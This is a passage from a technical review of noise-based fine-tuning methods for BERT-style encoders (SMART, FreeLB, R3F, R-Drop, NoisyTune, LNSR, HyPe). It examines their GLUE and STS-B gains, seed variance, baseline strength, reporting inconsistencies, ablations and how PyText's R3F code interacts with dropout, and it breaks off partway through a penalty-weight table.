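If η is noise on the weights, this is half the trace of the Hessian with respect to the weights, and the drift leads to flatter minima. For noise added to a representation, the Hessian is taken with respect to that representation, and the drift leads to functions with smaller slopes, which need not lie at flatter minima in weight space. Shalova and colleagues treat dropout but not additive noise on representations, so the second case is an inference from their general theorem. Applying the theorem also requires a loss that can reach zero, which cross-entropy cannot do.

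Fresh random noise on the labels adds only a constant to the average squared error, so the formula produces no drift. Shalova and colleagues confirm an earlier result that the randomness of each gradient step still moves the weights towards a lower Hessian trace, but more slowly. With learning rate α, this takes on the order of 1/(α²σ²) steps, compared with 1/(ασ²) for noise that has a direct effect. For α = 0.1 and σ² = 0.01, that is about 10,000 steps rather than 1,000.

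Training with noise on the labels, or equivalently on a regression output, has been proved to drift towards flat weights, even though this noise does not, on average, make the encoder less sensitive to its input. Noise on a representation also shifts the prediction at random, so it may cause a similar drift as a secondary effect. That effect would fade as training makes the model less sensitive to the noise.

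Very small noise is a further difficulty for the argument, because the speed of the direct drift is proportional to σ². For activations of about 1, the noise of 0.00001 in R3F and HyPe has about a billionth of the variance of ordinary dropout. If the drift took 1,000 steps with dropout, it would take roughly a trillion with this noise, but three epochs on RTE last only 234 steps. A drift towards flatter weights or smoother functions is therefore unlikely to explain any improvement that such small noise brings to a fine-tuned model.

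## Benchmark comparisons on classification and regression tasks

Nearly every paper that proposes one of these methods reports higher GLUE scores than plain fine-tuning. Most of the gains are below three points. They tend to be largest on small datasets, and some come more from a weak baseline than from the noise. Unless otherwise noted, the scores below are from the development sets, and gains are in points on each task's usual metric.

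### Set-ups and reported gains

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *NoisyTune*, put their noise into the pretrained weights, so their results are a useful comparison for noise on representations. The main comparisons had these set-ups:

| Method | Encoders | Score reported | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | BERT-base, RoBERTa-large | One per task | 4 learning rates, 3 batch sizes, 3 penalty weights |
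| FreeLB | RoBERTa-large | Median of 5 seeds | The same for every seed |
| R3F, R4F | RoBERTa-large | Best and median of 10 seeds | 4 penalty weights, 2 noise types |
| R-Drop | BERT-base, RoBERTa-large | One per task | 3 penalty weights |
| NoisyTune | Base versions of BERT, XLNet, RoBERTa and ELECTRA | Mean of 5 seeds | 4 learning rates, 6 training lengths, 3 batch sizes, 7 noise levels |
| LNSR | BERT-large, RoBERTa-large | Mean, spread and best of 25 seeds | 3 learning rates, 3 batch sizes, 5 penalty weights |
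| HyPe | Large versions of BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and ELECTRA | Mean and spread of 3 seeds | 4 learning rates, 2 noise scales |

The next table gives each method's gain over the plain baseline in its own paper, with tasks ordered by training-set size. The LNSR and HyPe rows use their ordinary Gaussian versions. HyPe's gains on MRPC and QQP are in F1, and the others are in accuracy. R3F and R4F have a separate table further down.

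| Method and encoder | RTE | MRPC | CoLA | SST-2 | QNLI | QQP | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART, BERT-base | 7.7 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| SMART, RoBERTa-large | 5.4 | unclear | 2.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| FreeLB, RoBERTa-large | 2.5 | 0.7 | 3.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| R-Drop, BERT-base | 2.9 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| R-Drop, RoBERTa-large | 1.8 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
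| NoisyTune, BERT-base | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| NoisyTune, RoBERTa-base | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| LNSR, BERT-large | 3.2 | 0.9 | 2.8 | – | – | – | – |
| LNSR, RoBERTa-large | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | – | – | – | – |
| HyPe, BERT-large | 2.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 | – | – | – | – |
| HyPe, RoBERTa-large | 1.1 | −0.05 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.3 |

### What a small development set can measure

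RTE has 277 development examples, so each score has a standard error of about 2.7 points from sampling. Two models tested on the same examples share much of this sampling error, so the standard error of the difference between their scores can be smaller, depending on how often they disagree. Suppose a model trained with noise gets 23 examples right that the plain model gets wrong, and the plain model gets 17 right that the noise-trained model gets wrong. The gain is six examples, or 2.2 points, with a standard error of about √40/277, or 2.3 points. A gain of this size from a single pair of runs is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

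Variation between seeds is a second source of error. If the standard deviations across n seeds are s₁ and s₂, the difference between the two means has a standard error of √((s₁² + s₂²)/n). For HyPe with BERT-large on RTE, the deviations are 2.18 and 1.64 over three seeds, so the standard error is 1.6 points, compared with a gain of 2.1. For LNSR, they are 1.84 and 1.55 over 25 seeds, so the standard error is 0.5 points, compared with a gain of 3.2. LNSR's gain is therefore very unlikely to be due to the choice of seeds. But all 25 runs answer the same 277 questions, so extra seeds don't reduce the first source of error.

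Aghajanyan and colleagues compare the best of ten R3F runs with FreeLB's published scores, which are medians of five. This favors R3F, because if scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten runs is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. On RTE, R3F scores 88.5% and FreeLB 88.1%, but FreeLB's standard deviation was 1.2, so its best of ten would probably be about 90%. When both scores are medians, FreeLB is ahead on four of the seven tasks and R3F on three. Aghajanyan and colleagues say that their methods match or exceed FreeLB on median runs, but their table of medians has no FreeLB scores.

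Finally, researchers usually choose their settings on the same development set that they report. HyPe had eight combinations of learning rate and noise scale to choose from, while plain fine-tuning had four learning rates. Suppose all these settings are equally good, and the mean of three seeds on RTE has a standard error of 1.2 points. The best of four such means would then be about 1.2 points too high on average, and the best of eight about 1.7. HyPe would come out half a point ahead without any real advantage. (This treats the settings as independent, which overstates the effect if they share seeds.)

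### Strong and weak baselines

SMART and R-Drop brought BERT-base to almost the same accuracy on RTE, 71.2% and 71.1%. The reported gain is 7.7 points for SMART but 2.9 for R-Drop, because the plain baseline scored 63.5% in Jiang and colleagues' SMART experiments and 68.2% in Liang and colleagues' R-Drop experiments. The baselines differ more on CoLA, at 54.7 for SMART and 62.3 for R-Drop. SMART's own CoLA score, 59.1, is below the R-Drop baseline.

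Plain fine-tuning results for RoBERTa-large also differ between papers. Its accuracy on RTE without noise is 81.0% in the experiments of Hua and colleagues, 81.7% in those of Yuan and colleagues, and 85.6% in *FreeLB*. R-Drop, the best single method in Yuan and colleagues' RoBERTa experiments, also scored 85.6%, which only matches the plain fine-tuning result in *FreeLB*. Training length may explain part of the gap. Hua and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues trained RoBERTa for at most three epochs, whereas Aghajanyan and colleagues trained it for about ten and reached 87.4% without noise. This fits the earlier finding that many runs on small datasets do poorly because training stops too soon.

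Aghajanyan and colleagues deserve credit for testing against a stronger baseline, "Standard++", which adds bias correction and longer training to the usual recipe. They also gave every method the same search budget. Each cell below gives the best score from ten seeds, then the median.

| Fine-tuning of RoBERTa-large | RTE | MRPC | CoLA | SST-2 | QNLI | QQP | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
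| Standard | 86.6 / 86.6 | 89.1 / 84.4 | 68.0 / 66.2 | 96.4 / 96.4 | 94.7 / 92.1 | 92.2 / 91.9 | 90.2 / 90.2 |
| Standard++ | 87.4 / 87.4 | 91.1 / 89.1 | 69.4 / 68.4 | 96.9 / 96.9 | 94.8 / 92.5 | 92.2 / 92.1 | 91.0 / 90.8 |
| R3F | 88.5 / 88.4 | 91.6 / 91.2 | 71.2 / 70.6 | 97.0 / 96.2 | 95.3 / 95.1 | 92.4 / 92.1 | 91.1 / 91.1 |
| R4F | 88.8 / 88.3 | 90.9 / 90.1 | 70.6 / 70.1 | 97.1 / 96.8 | 95.1 / 94.8 | 92.5 / 91.8 | 90.1 / 90.0 |

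The paper states that R3F and R4F "unanimously improve" on both baselines. R3F's best runs do, but its median ties with Standard++ on QQP and is lower on SST-2. R4F falls short even in its best runs, with 90.1% on MNLI, below both baselines, and 90.9% on MRPC, below Standard++. These results therefore give little support for the constraint on the head that R4F adds to R3F.

Averaged over the seven tasks, the median rises by 1.3 points from Standard to Standard++, and by another 1.1 with R3F. Noise therefore seems to help beyond the simple fixes in Standard++, though those fixes help at least as much.

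Some of these medians look doubtful. Standard++'s median equals its best score on both RTE and SST-2, which would require at least six of the ten runs to tie for the best score, and that is hard to believe on RTE. If the printed medians are really best scores, R3F's median gain on RTE is larger than reported, and its loss on SST-2 may not exist. R3F's largest median gain, 2.6 points on QNLI, also depends on a baseline whose median is 2.3 points below its best run.

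### Gains from avoiding failed runs

On average over RTE, MRPC, CoLA and STS-B, the better version of HyPe gained 1.60 points with BERT-large and 0.89 with RoBERTa-large. The gains with the other two encoders are far larger, at 5.80 with ELECTRA-large and 10.45 with XLNet-large. (Yuan and colleagues' text gives 7.45 for XLNet, but the scores in their table give 10.45.)

Both large average gains come from tasks where the baseline collapsed. With ELECTRA, CoLA accounts for 97% of the total gain, and the other three tasks improve by an average of 0.24 points. With XLNet, most of the gain comes from CoLA and nearly all the rest from RTE, where the plain runs had a standard deviation of 11.63. The average gain is 0.37 points on MRPC and STS-B, where the plain runs were stable.

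ELECTRA's three runs without noise on CoLA have a mean of 46.41 and a standard deviation of 32.83. One run at 0, the score for uninformed guessing, and two near 69.6 would produce almost exactly these figures. If so, the two successful runs scored slightly higher than the 68.88 average of HyPe with Gaussian noise, and the noise would only have reduced the number of failures. Even that could be luck, because if a third of all runs fail, three runs in a row succeed 30% of the time. HyPe with uniform noise averaged only 51.01 on CoLA, with a standard deviation of 25.34, so at least one of its runs also went badly.

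Yuan and colleagues also cut each GLUE training set to 1,000 examples and fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on it. Here the uniform version of HyPe raised the average of nine scores from 72.99 to 80.95:

| Task, 1,000 training examples | Plain | HyPe, uniform noise |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, matched | 60.90 ± 11.89 | 80.17 ± 0.73 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 62.56 ± 11.43 | 81.43 ± 0.63 |
| RTE | 61.61 ± 6.95 | 78.58 ± 5.02 |
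| CoLA | 43.20 ± 12.26 | 56.34 ± 2.23 |
| QQP | 73.92 ± 3.59 | 76.38 ± 0.77 |
| STS-B | 89.28 ± 0.07 | 89.77 ± 0.41 |
| MRPC | 88.02 ± 0.80 | 88.49 ± 0.11 |
| SST-2 | 92.47 ± 0.68 | 92.51 ± 0.47 |
| QNLI | 84.94 ± 1.14 | 84.86 ± 1.19 |

The first four rows account for 95% of the total gain, and their baselines vary the most from seed to seed. The average gain on the other five is 0.7 points. Fewer bad runs would benefit someone who can do only one run on 1,000 examples. But three epochs, the length Yuan and colleagues used for RoBERTa on the full datasets, would be only about 190 steps here, and in Mosbach and colleagues' experiments on similar subsets, longer training alone prevented nearly all failures. HyPe's advantage on tiny datasets remains unproven without a comparison to a plain baseline trained for longer.

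### Dataset size and encoder strength

On the four large GLUE tasks, HyPe's average gain with RoBERTa-large was 0.17 points with Gaussian noise and 0.22 with uniform noise. The gains with RoBERTa on small tasks were larger, at 0.46 and 0.89, so dataset size seems to matter. The 1.60-point gain on small tasks came from BERT, so comparing it with the RoBERTa results on large tasks would overstate the effect of dataset size.

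On MNLI, the largest of the four, HyPe lowered accuracy from 90.58% to 90.32% with Gaussian noise and to 90.25% with uniform noise. Accuracy on this task varies little between seeds, and the drop with Gaussian noise is more than four times its standard error. That drop is trivial in practice, at about 26 of the 9,815 development examples, but it contradicts the idea that the noise is always harmless.

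Jiang and colleagues varied the amount of data within one task, which is a better test than comparing different tasks. They started from MT-DNN, a BERT model already trained on several tasks at once, and fine-tuned it on parts of SNLI, a large entailment dataset. The version with SMART gained 0.6 points with 549 examples, 0.8 with 5,493, 0.3 with 54,936 and 0.1 with the full 549,367. On SciTail, a set of science questions recast as entailment, the gains stayed between 0.2 and 0.4 from 23 examples to 23,596. (The two starting models had also seen slightly different sets of tasks, so SMART may not be the only cause.)

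Gains are also possible on large datasets. R-Drop raised BERT-base's score by 1.7 points on MNLI, more than it did on CoLA, which has about a fiftieth as many training examples. On SQuAD, where the model marks the answer to a question in a passage, Hua and colleagues found gains of 0.1 to 0.5 points in exact matches over five seeds.

The benefit may also depend on the kind of example. Jiang and colleagues grouped examples from part of the MNLI development set by how much the five annotators of each example agreed on its label. SMART improved RoBERTa's accuracy at every level of agreement, and improved it most on examples where the annotators disagreed. A smoother function might help with these examples because they probably lie near the boundary between two labels.

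Stronger encoders tend to gain less. R-Drop's average gain over the GLUE tasks is 1.21 points with BERT-base and 0.80 with RoBERTa-large, and SMART's gains on RTE and CoLA also shrink. The decline is steepest for LNSR. With BERT-large, ordinary LNSR gained 3.18 points on RTE and 2.81 on CoLA. With RoBERTa-large, it gained 0.49 and 0.05, both smaller than their standard errors over 25 seeds. Hua and colleagues report very small p-values for all four tasks, but these can hardly apply to ordinary LNSR with RoBERTa. LNSR did halve RoBERTa's standard deviation on RTE, from 2.96 to 1.49. This comparison uses more seeds than any other here, and it gives little evidence that plain Gaussian noise makes a strong encoder more accurate.

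The gains show no such trend with model size alone. Yuan and colleagues tested HyPe on four sizes of DeBERTa and found average gains on the small tasks of 0.72, 0.29, 0.63 and 0.39 points, from the smallest model to the largest. They trained for six epochs because the usual three-epoch settings had given poor results with DeBERTa, and for every task except CoLA they started from models already fine-tuned on MNLI. The baselines seem to have trained well, with RTE accuracies between 84.84% and 92.06%. About half a point is therefore a fair estimate of what HyPe adds when plain fine-tuning already works, though part of that gain may come from choosing settings on the development set.

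### Rankings between methods

Papers in this field usually rank their own method first, and the rankings rarely hold when the encoder changes. HyPe beat R-Drop by 0.15 points on the small-task average with BERT-large, but with RoBERTa-large, R-Drop averaged 84.47, R3F 83.94, NoisyTune 83.93 and the better version of HyPe 83.70. Three seeds are too few to confirm differences this small. NoisyTune scores about as well as the others without adding noise to representations, which complicates the theory that such noise produces the gains. In Wu and colleagues' own experiments, NoisyTune improved results for all 36 combinations of encoder and task, by 0.2 to 1.7 points.

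Hua and colleagues write that both versions of LNSR outperform every baseline. Ordinary LNSR does not. With RoBERTa-large on RTE it averaged 81.48%, below all five of the other remedies they tested, including two that use no noise at all: a penalty on moving away from the pretrained weights, and a form of gradient clipping. The in-manifold version came first on every task with RoBERTa, but a second table in the same paper gives different results for the same task and noise level:

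| In-manifold LNSR, RoBERTa-large | Main comparison | Test of noise levels | FreeLB, same paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 82.92 | 82.10 | 82.85 |
| MRPC, accuracy | 90.25 | 88.64 | 89.67 |
| CoLA | 65.92 | 65.63 | 64.88 |

FreeLB is ahead on RTE and MRPC in the second set of figures, and the gain over plain fine-tuning on MRPC is 0.13 points instead of 1.74.

MRPC scores have also been mixed up because the task has two metrics, accuracy and F1, and F1 is usually higher. Yuan and colleagues report F1, but the LNSR score of 88.50 in their comparison is an accuracy. The matching F1 is 90.42. Using it raises LNSR's average from 78.85 to 79.33, from just below plain fine-tuning to just above it. The comparison is still uneven because the LNSR scores come from different experiments with a weaker baseline. LNSR gained about 1.9 points on this average over its own baseline, more than HyPe's 1.6.

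Jiang and colleagues made a similar mistake that favours their own method. Their table gives SMART with RoBERTa-large an F1 of 92.1 on MRPC and lists FreeLB's 91.4 as an F1 too, but *FreeLB* reports that number as an accuracy. SMART's accuracy was 89.2%, 2.2 points below FreeLB's. The 90.9 they give for plain RoBERTa is probably also an accuracy, since Liang and colleagues list it as one. If so, SMART lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on this task from 90.9% to 89.2%.

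### Regression on STS-B

Scores on STS-B are unusually stable. Even the XLNet and ELECTRA runs, which collapsed on CoLA, vary by less than 0.2 points here. Gains on this task therefore reflect improvements in models that trained successfully more than gains on most other tasks do. The HyPe and LNSR rows below use the average of the Pearson and Spearman correlations, and the others use Pearson alone. All values are multiplied by 100.

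| Method | Encoder | Plain | With the method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | BERT-base | 89.2 | 90.0 | 0.8 |
| SMART | RoBERTa-large | 92.4 | 92.8 | 0.4 |
| FreeLB | RoBERTa-large | 92.20 | 92.67 | 0.47 |
| R-Drop | BERT-base | 89.3 | 89.6 | 0.3 |
| R-Drop | RoBERTa-large | 92.4 | 92.5 | 0.1 |
| NoisyTune | BERT-base | 89.4 | 90.1 | 0.7 |
| NoisyTune | RoBERTa-base | 90.8 | 91.1 | 0.3 |
| LNSR | BERT-large | 89.38 | 90.23 | 0.85 |
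| LNSR | RoBERTa-large | 91.29 or 91.99 | 91.96 | 0.67 or −0.03 |
| HyPe | BERT-large | 90.07 | 90.37 | 0.30 |
| HyPe | RoBERTa-large | 91.90 | 92.22 | 0.32 |
| HyPe | XLNet-large | 91.68 | 91.87 | 0.19 |
| HyPe | ELECTRA-large | 92.27 | 92.37 | 0.10 |

Most of the gains are between 0.1 and 0.9 points. If the scores are treated as Pearson correlations, their squares give the share of the variation in human scores that a straight-line fit to the predictions explains. LNSR's gain with BERT-large then reduces the unexplained share from 20.1% to 18.6%, and HyPe's reduces it from 18.9% to 18.3%.

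Hua and colleagues give two values for the same plain RoBERTa baseline, 91.29 in their main comparison and 91.99 in their test of noise levels. Ordinary LNSR gains 0.67 points over the first value but nothing over the second, and the in-manifold version, at 92.03, gains 0.04 over the second. The higher value is closer to other groups' results for this encoder, which range from 91.90 to 92.4. The best single run also differs between the two tables (92.21 and 92.50), so the baselines seem to come from two sets of runs rather than a misprint. The evidence that LNSR helps RoBERTa on regression is therefore very weak.

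With 1,500 sentence pairs, a correlation of 0.90 has a standard error of about (1 − 0.90²)/√1,500, or 0.5 points. Comparing two models on the same pairs reduces this error, but calculating the reduction requires the individual predictions. Variation between seeds is easier to check. LNSR's gain with BERT-large is about seven times its standard error over 25 seeds, whereas HyPe's gain of 0.30 with the same encoder is smaller than its standard error of 0.46.

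Pearson correlation also does not measure one effect the theory predicts. A penalty on slopes flattens the learned function, which would pull the predicted similarity scores towards the middle of the scale. If every prediction moved halfway towards 2.5, the squared error could rise a great deal, but neither correlation would change. STS-B scores therefore show whether noise makes predicted scores correlate better with human scores, but not whether it brings them closer to the human scores.

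On STS-B, Yuan and colleagues measured gains from R3F of 0.14 points with BERT-large and 0.23 with RoBERTa-large, similar to the smaller gains in the table.

### Hidden test sets and independent tests

A server scores predictions against GLUE's hidden test labels, so researchers cannot choose settings on the data used for the final score. Yuan and colleagues submitted models with and without HyPe. With Gaussian noise, HyPe raised the average on the four small tasks by 2.30 points for BERT and 1.17 for RoBERTa. With uniform noise, the gains were 1.90 and 1.92. These gains are at least as large as those on the development sets, so choosing settings on the development sets cannot explain all of HyPe's advantage. RoBERTa's scores on SST-2 and QQP fell slightly with both kinds of noise.

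FreeLB raised the overall test score of BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4. RTE rose by 3.7 points and CoLA by 2.4, but accuracy on MRPC fell from 84.8% to 83.5%. For RoBERTa-large, the overall score of a seven-model ensemble rose from 88.5 to 88.8. SMART's effect on test scores is harder to isolate because Jiang and colleagues list a single RoBERTa model with SMART beside an ensemble without it. SMART's RTE accuracy was 92.0% on the development set but 87.9% on the test set, where the ensemble scored 88.2%.

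Tests by people with no method of their own to promote are even more useful, but they are scarce. *BERTer*, a student project by Saligram and Lanpouthakoun (2024), applied SMART's smoothness penalty to a BERT model that handled three tasks at once. Paraphrase accuracy rose from 36.9% to 48.5%, but sentiment accuracy fell from 31.4% to 25.3% and the similarity correlation fell from 0.199 to 0.123. The baseline was too poor to show whether the penalty helps a working model, even on paraphrase detection. Several of the project's models gave the same answer for every pair, and 36.9% is what a model scores by always answering "paraphrase". Always answering "not a paraphrase" scores about 63%, well above the result with SMART.

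A better test comes from *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (2026), which describes an encoder that labels personal information in text. Adding R-Drop to an intermediate version of the training recipe raised F1 by 0.6 points on a seven-language test. Adding it with the same penalty weight to a later recipe lowered F1 by 0.5 points on 1,267 documents in twenty languages (95% interval −0.80 to −0.20), and the developers left it out. The two tests used different documents and averaging methods, so the change of recipe may not fully explain the reversal. Still, the earlier gain did not predict the later result, which is a reason to test these methods on the recipe they will be used with.

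## Ablation experiments: noise, consistency penalty or dropout

Fine-tuning methods that add noise usually change something else as well, so a benchmark gain may not come from the noise alone. LNSR and R3F add a loss term and a second forward pass, while HyPe turns off dropout. Ablation experiments remove or replace one component at a time to find which one produces the gain. The few published ablations of these methods have conflicting results on whether noise alone is enough.

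### LNSR with and without its penalty

Hua and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, using BERT-large and 25 seeds per setting. In two settings, they added noise to the hidden states and trained on the task loss alone. The table gives means and standard deviations.

| BERT-large | RTE | MRPC, accuracy | CoLA | STS-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 3 epochs | 70.13 ± 1.84 | 87.57 ± 0.92 | 60.54 ± 1.49 | 89.38 ± 0.53 |
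| Plain, 4 epochs | 70.69 ± 1.97 | 88.15 ± 0.65 | 60.69 ± 1.24 | 89.29 ± 0.56 |
| Gaussian noise, task loss only | 70.62 ± 1.56 | 87.95 ± 0.83 | 60.18 ± 1.58 | 89.34 ± 0.51 |
| In-manifold noise, task loss only | 73.14 ± 2.11 | 87.41 ± 0.67 | 61.62 ± 1.76 | 90.07 ± 0.81 |
| Gaussian noise with LNSR's penalty | 73.31 ± 1.55 | 88.50 ± 0.56 | 63.35 ± 1.05 | 90.23 ± 0.31 |
| In-manifold noise with LNSR's penalty | 74.33 ± 1.78 | 87.92 ± 0.62 | 63.44 ± 1.01 | 90.32 ± 0.29 |

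Gaussian noise in the task loss barely changes the baseline scores. The changes on RTE, CoLA and STS-B are 0.49, −0.36 and −0.04 points, all within about one standard error. Adding the consistency penalty raises these scores by another 2.69, 3.17 and 0.89 points, or six to eight standard errors. On MRPC it adds 0.55 points, a little under three standard errors.

This is surprising, because the earlier expansion gave both uses of noise a similar slope term. One possible reason is that the terms differ in strength. In the task loss, the size of the noise fixes the term's strength, whereas LNSR sums squared differences over all layers and multiplies the total by a chosen weight. If a hidden vector has length 16 and the disturbance stays at 5% of that length, each layer contributes 0.8² = 0.64, and 24 layers contribute about 15 before weighting. By comparison, a model that guesses between two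 labels has a task loss of 0.69. Code that averages over the vector's 1,024 entries instead of summing them would give a total of only 0.015. The ablation may therefore compare weak smoothing with strong smoothing, as well as two ways of applying it.

In-manifold noise improves most scores even without the consistency penalty, although Hua and colleagues conclude that perturbation alone brings no satisfying improvement. It gains 3.01 points on RTE, almost as much as the 3.18 from Gaussian noise with the penalty. On STS-B it gains 0.69 of 0.85 points, and on CoLA 1.08 of 2.81. Only MRPC accuracy falls. In-manifold noise moves a word towards its neighbours in the vocabulary, which is a bit like replacing it with a related word. This may give a more useful training example than a vector unlike any word.

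The size of the noise, as well as its direction, may explain part of the difference. The Gaussian noise in LNSR is about 5% of the vector's length, while the mix ratios for in-manifold noise range from 0.1 to 0.2. If those ratios are also proportions of the original vector's length, the in-manifold noise is two to four times as large. A fair comparison would give both kinds of noise the same length.

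The four-epoch row is a test of whether LNSR's gains come simply from more computation. One extra epoch adds 0.56 points on RTE and 0.15 on CoLA, too little to account for LNSR's gains. But this is a mild test, because in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues described earlier, much longer training alone raised RTE accuracy most of the way to LNSR's 73.31%.

Dropout could also be part of LNSR's penalty. If the clean and noisy passes use separate dropout masks, their hidden states differ even without added noise. At the sizes given earlier, 0.33 per entry for dropout and 0.05 for LNSR's noise, two independent masks at one point in the network would contribute about 89 times as much to the squared difference as the noise. LNSR would then mostly train the model to resist dropout, which would explain why the same Gaussian noise has so little effect without the penalty.

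There is some evidence against this explanation. Fraternal dropout, an older method, penalises squared differences between the hidden states of two dropout passes, much like LNSR with its noise set to zero. In the *Appendix for “R-Drop”*, Liang and colleagues report that it raised the BLEU score on German-to-English translation only from 34.78 with plain training to 35.04. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The translation model was small and trained from scratch, so the result may not carry over to fine-tuning BERT.

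### HyPe changes two things at once

HyPe reports gains from training on the task loss with Gaussian noise and no consistency penalty, which seems to contradict LNSR's ablation. But HyPe replaces the plain baseline's dropout with noise, so the comparison changes two things. Separating their effects takes all four combinations of noise and dropout, and Yuan and colleagues report three. Each cell is the average over STS-B, CoLA, MRPC and RTE for BERT-large with three seeds.

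| | Dropout on | Dropout off |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 79.15 | No run |
| HyPe's Gaussian noise | 79.92 | 80.75 |

Adding noise while keeping dropout on accounts for 0.77 points of the total gain of 1.60, and then switching dropout off adds the other 0.83. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the benefits of noise and dropout partly overlap, but the same numbers would also appear if removing dropout helped BERT on these tasks and the noise did little. No run omits both noise and dropout, so these results don't show what the noise does without dropout. The standard error of a difference between two three-seed averages is about 0.6 points, so neither part of the gain is reliable by itself.

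The scale of the noise is a better clue. Yuan and colleagues varied it over three orders of magnitude, and the averages in the last column follow from their task scores:

| Noise | σ | STS-B | CoLA | MRPC | RTE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, dropout on | – | 90.07 | 63.63 | 90.67 | 72.24 | 79.15 |
| Gaussian | 0.00001 | 90.37 | 66.26 | 91.14 | 74.37 | 80.54 |
| Gaussian | 0.0001 | 90.29 | 64.71 | 91.98 | 73.16 | 80.04 |
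| Gaussian | 0.001 | 90.37 | 64.94 | 91.73 | 72.80 | 79.96 |
| Gaussian | 0.01 | 90.36 | 64.60 | 91.61 | 74.13 | 80.18 |
| Uniform | 0.00001 | 90.24 | 65.48 | 92.12 | 73.65 | 80.37 |
| Uniform | 0.0001 | 90.31 | 65.13 | 91.83 | 74.49 | 80.44 |

(The headline average of 80.75 takes the better of two scales for each task, which is why no single row reaches it.)

The scores hardly depend on σ. From 0.00001 to 0.01, the variance of the noise grows by a factor of a million, and so does the extra loss that the small-noise theory predicts. If the noise caused the gain, the scores should change at least somewhat over this range. One would expect flat scores if all these amounts were too small to matter and the gain came from something else the six noisy rows share, such as the missing dropout. For entries of about 1, even the largest σ in the table is a fifth of LNSR's noise, and LNSR's Gaussian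 noise did not help BERT-large when added in the task loss.

This is an inference, and the run with both noise and dropout is weak evidence against it. If the noise had no effect, that run should have matched the plain baseline of 79.15, but it averaged 79.92. The difference is 1.3 standard errors, so it could easily be chance.

### What R3F compares

R3F uses the same tiny σ of 0.00001, this time in a consistency penalty. Whether the noise matters there depends on what else differs between the two passes. In Facebook's *Source code for pytext.models.r3f_models*, which implements R3F for the company's PyText library, a training step goes as follows:

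1. The model processes the batch in the ordinary way.
2. The code attaches a small function to the embedding layer that returns the embeddings plus fresh noise.
3. The model processes the same batch again, through the same forward function as before.
4. The code removes the function, computes the symmetric KL between the two sets of outputs and adds it to the task loss from the clean pass.

These steps neither turn dropout off nor reuse the first pass's dropout mask, so with dropout on, the passes would differ even without the added noise. Aghajanyan and colleagues' published command for running R3F on RTE sets both ordinary and attention dropout to 0.1.

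The code also blocks the gradient from the noisy pass to the embeddings, but lets gradients flow through both outputs in the rest of the model. This supports the higher estimate given earlier of how much computation R3F needs. The code sums the KL over the batch, and a division by the batch size is commented out. If the task loss is an average, as is usual, a batch of eight makes the default penalty weight of 0.5 act like a weight of 4.

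### How much of the KL comes from the noise

A rough calculation shows that dropout disturbs the embeddings far more than R3F's Gaussian noise does. Suppose the entries of an embedding are about 0.05 in size. Dropout at 0.1 then disturbs each entry with a standard deviation of 0.05 × 0.33 = 0.0167, which is 1,667 times the noise's standard deviation of 0.00001. The symmetric KL grows with the square of the disturbance, and dropout applies two independent masks, so dropout contributes 2 × 1,667², or about 5.6 million, times as much to it as the noise does.

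For absolute values, take a two-class model that gives the likelier class a probability of 0.8, so that p(1 − p) = 0.16. If dropout on the embeddings shifts the difference between the logits by a typical 0.1, then:

- two dropout masks give a KL of 0.16 × 2 × 0.1² = 0.0032;
- the noise shifts the logits by 0.1/1,667 = 0.00006 and gives a KL of 0.16 × 0.00006² = 0.0000000006.

The calculation makes the simplifying assumption that the model is equally sensitive to both kinds of disturbance. But even if the noise were 100 times as effective for its size, it would contribute only about 0.2% of the penalty. The calculation also leaves out the dropout in every layer above the embeddings.

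Rounding to 16 bits weakens the noise further. The published RTE command trains in 16-bit precision with uniform noise, and the PyText code converts the noise to the embeddings' number format before adding it. The noise changes an embedding entry only if it exceeds half the gap to the next 16-bit number.

| Size of the entry | Gap to the next 16-bit number | Entries changed by uniform noise | Entries changed by Gaussian noise |
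|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0000076 | 62% | 70% |
| 0.02 | 0.000015 | 24% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 0.000031 | None | 13% |
| 0.1 | 0.000061 | None | 0.2% |
| 1 | 0.00098 | None | None |

Uniform noise never changes an entry larger in magnitude than about 0.031. If the entries follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05, 53% of them are that large. Any changes to smaller entries are close in size to the rounding errors that 16-bit arithmetic makes in the next layers anyway. The noise is 0.0002 times the size of an entry of 0.05, and rounding can change normalised activations just above 1 by up to 0.0005.

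### R3F as a form of R-Drop

If the noise contributes almost nothing, R3F compares two dropout passes, as R-Drop does. The two methods then differ only in the number of task losses and the weight of the KL term. This is an inference from the code and the arithmetic. Aghajanyan and colleagues report no run of R3F without dropout or without noise, and nobody else appears to have published one.

The benchmark scores fit the inference but don't prove it. *Appendix for "R-Drop"* lists the same dropout rate and number of updates per task as the R3F paper. Over the seven classification tasks that both groups tested with RoBERTa-large, R-Drop averages 89.3 and the median R3F run averages 89.2. Yuan and colleagues ran both methods on the small tasks. With BERT-large, R3F averaged 80.52 and R-Drop 80.60, and the RoBERTa-large averages given earlier differ by only 1.4 standard errors. However, unrelated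 methods often score this close on GLUE. For example, NoisyTune, which perturbs only the initial weights, came within 0.01 points of R3F in the same RoBERTa comparison.

The penalty weights are harder to reconcile. Liang and colleagues found R-Drop sensitive to its weight with BERT-base (the second column uses the earlier conversion, λ = α/4):

| α in R-Drop | Equivalent λ in R3F | MRPC | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI |
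|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 84.30 | 92.54 | 84.20 | 91.21 |
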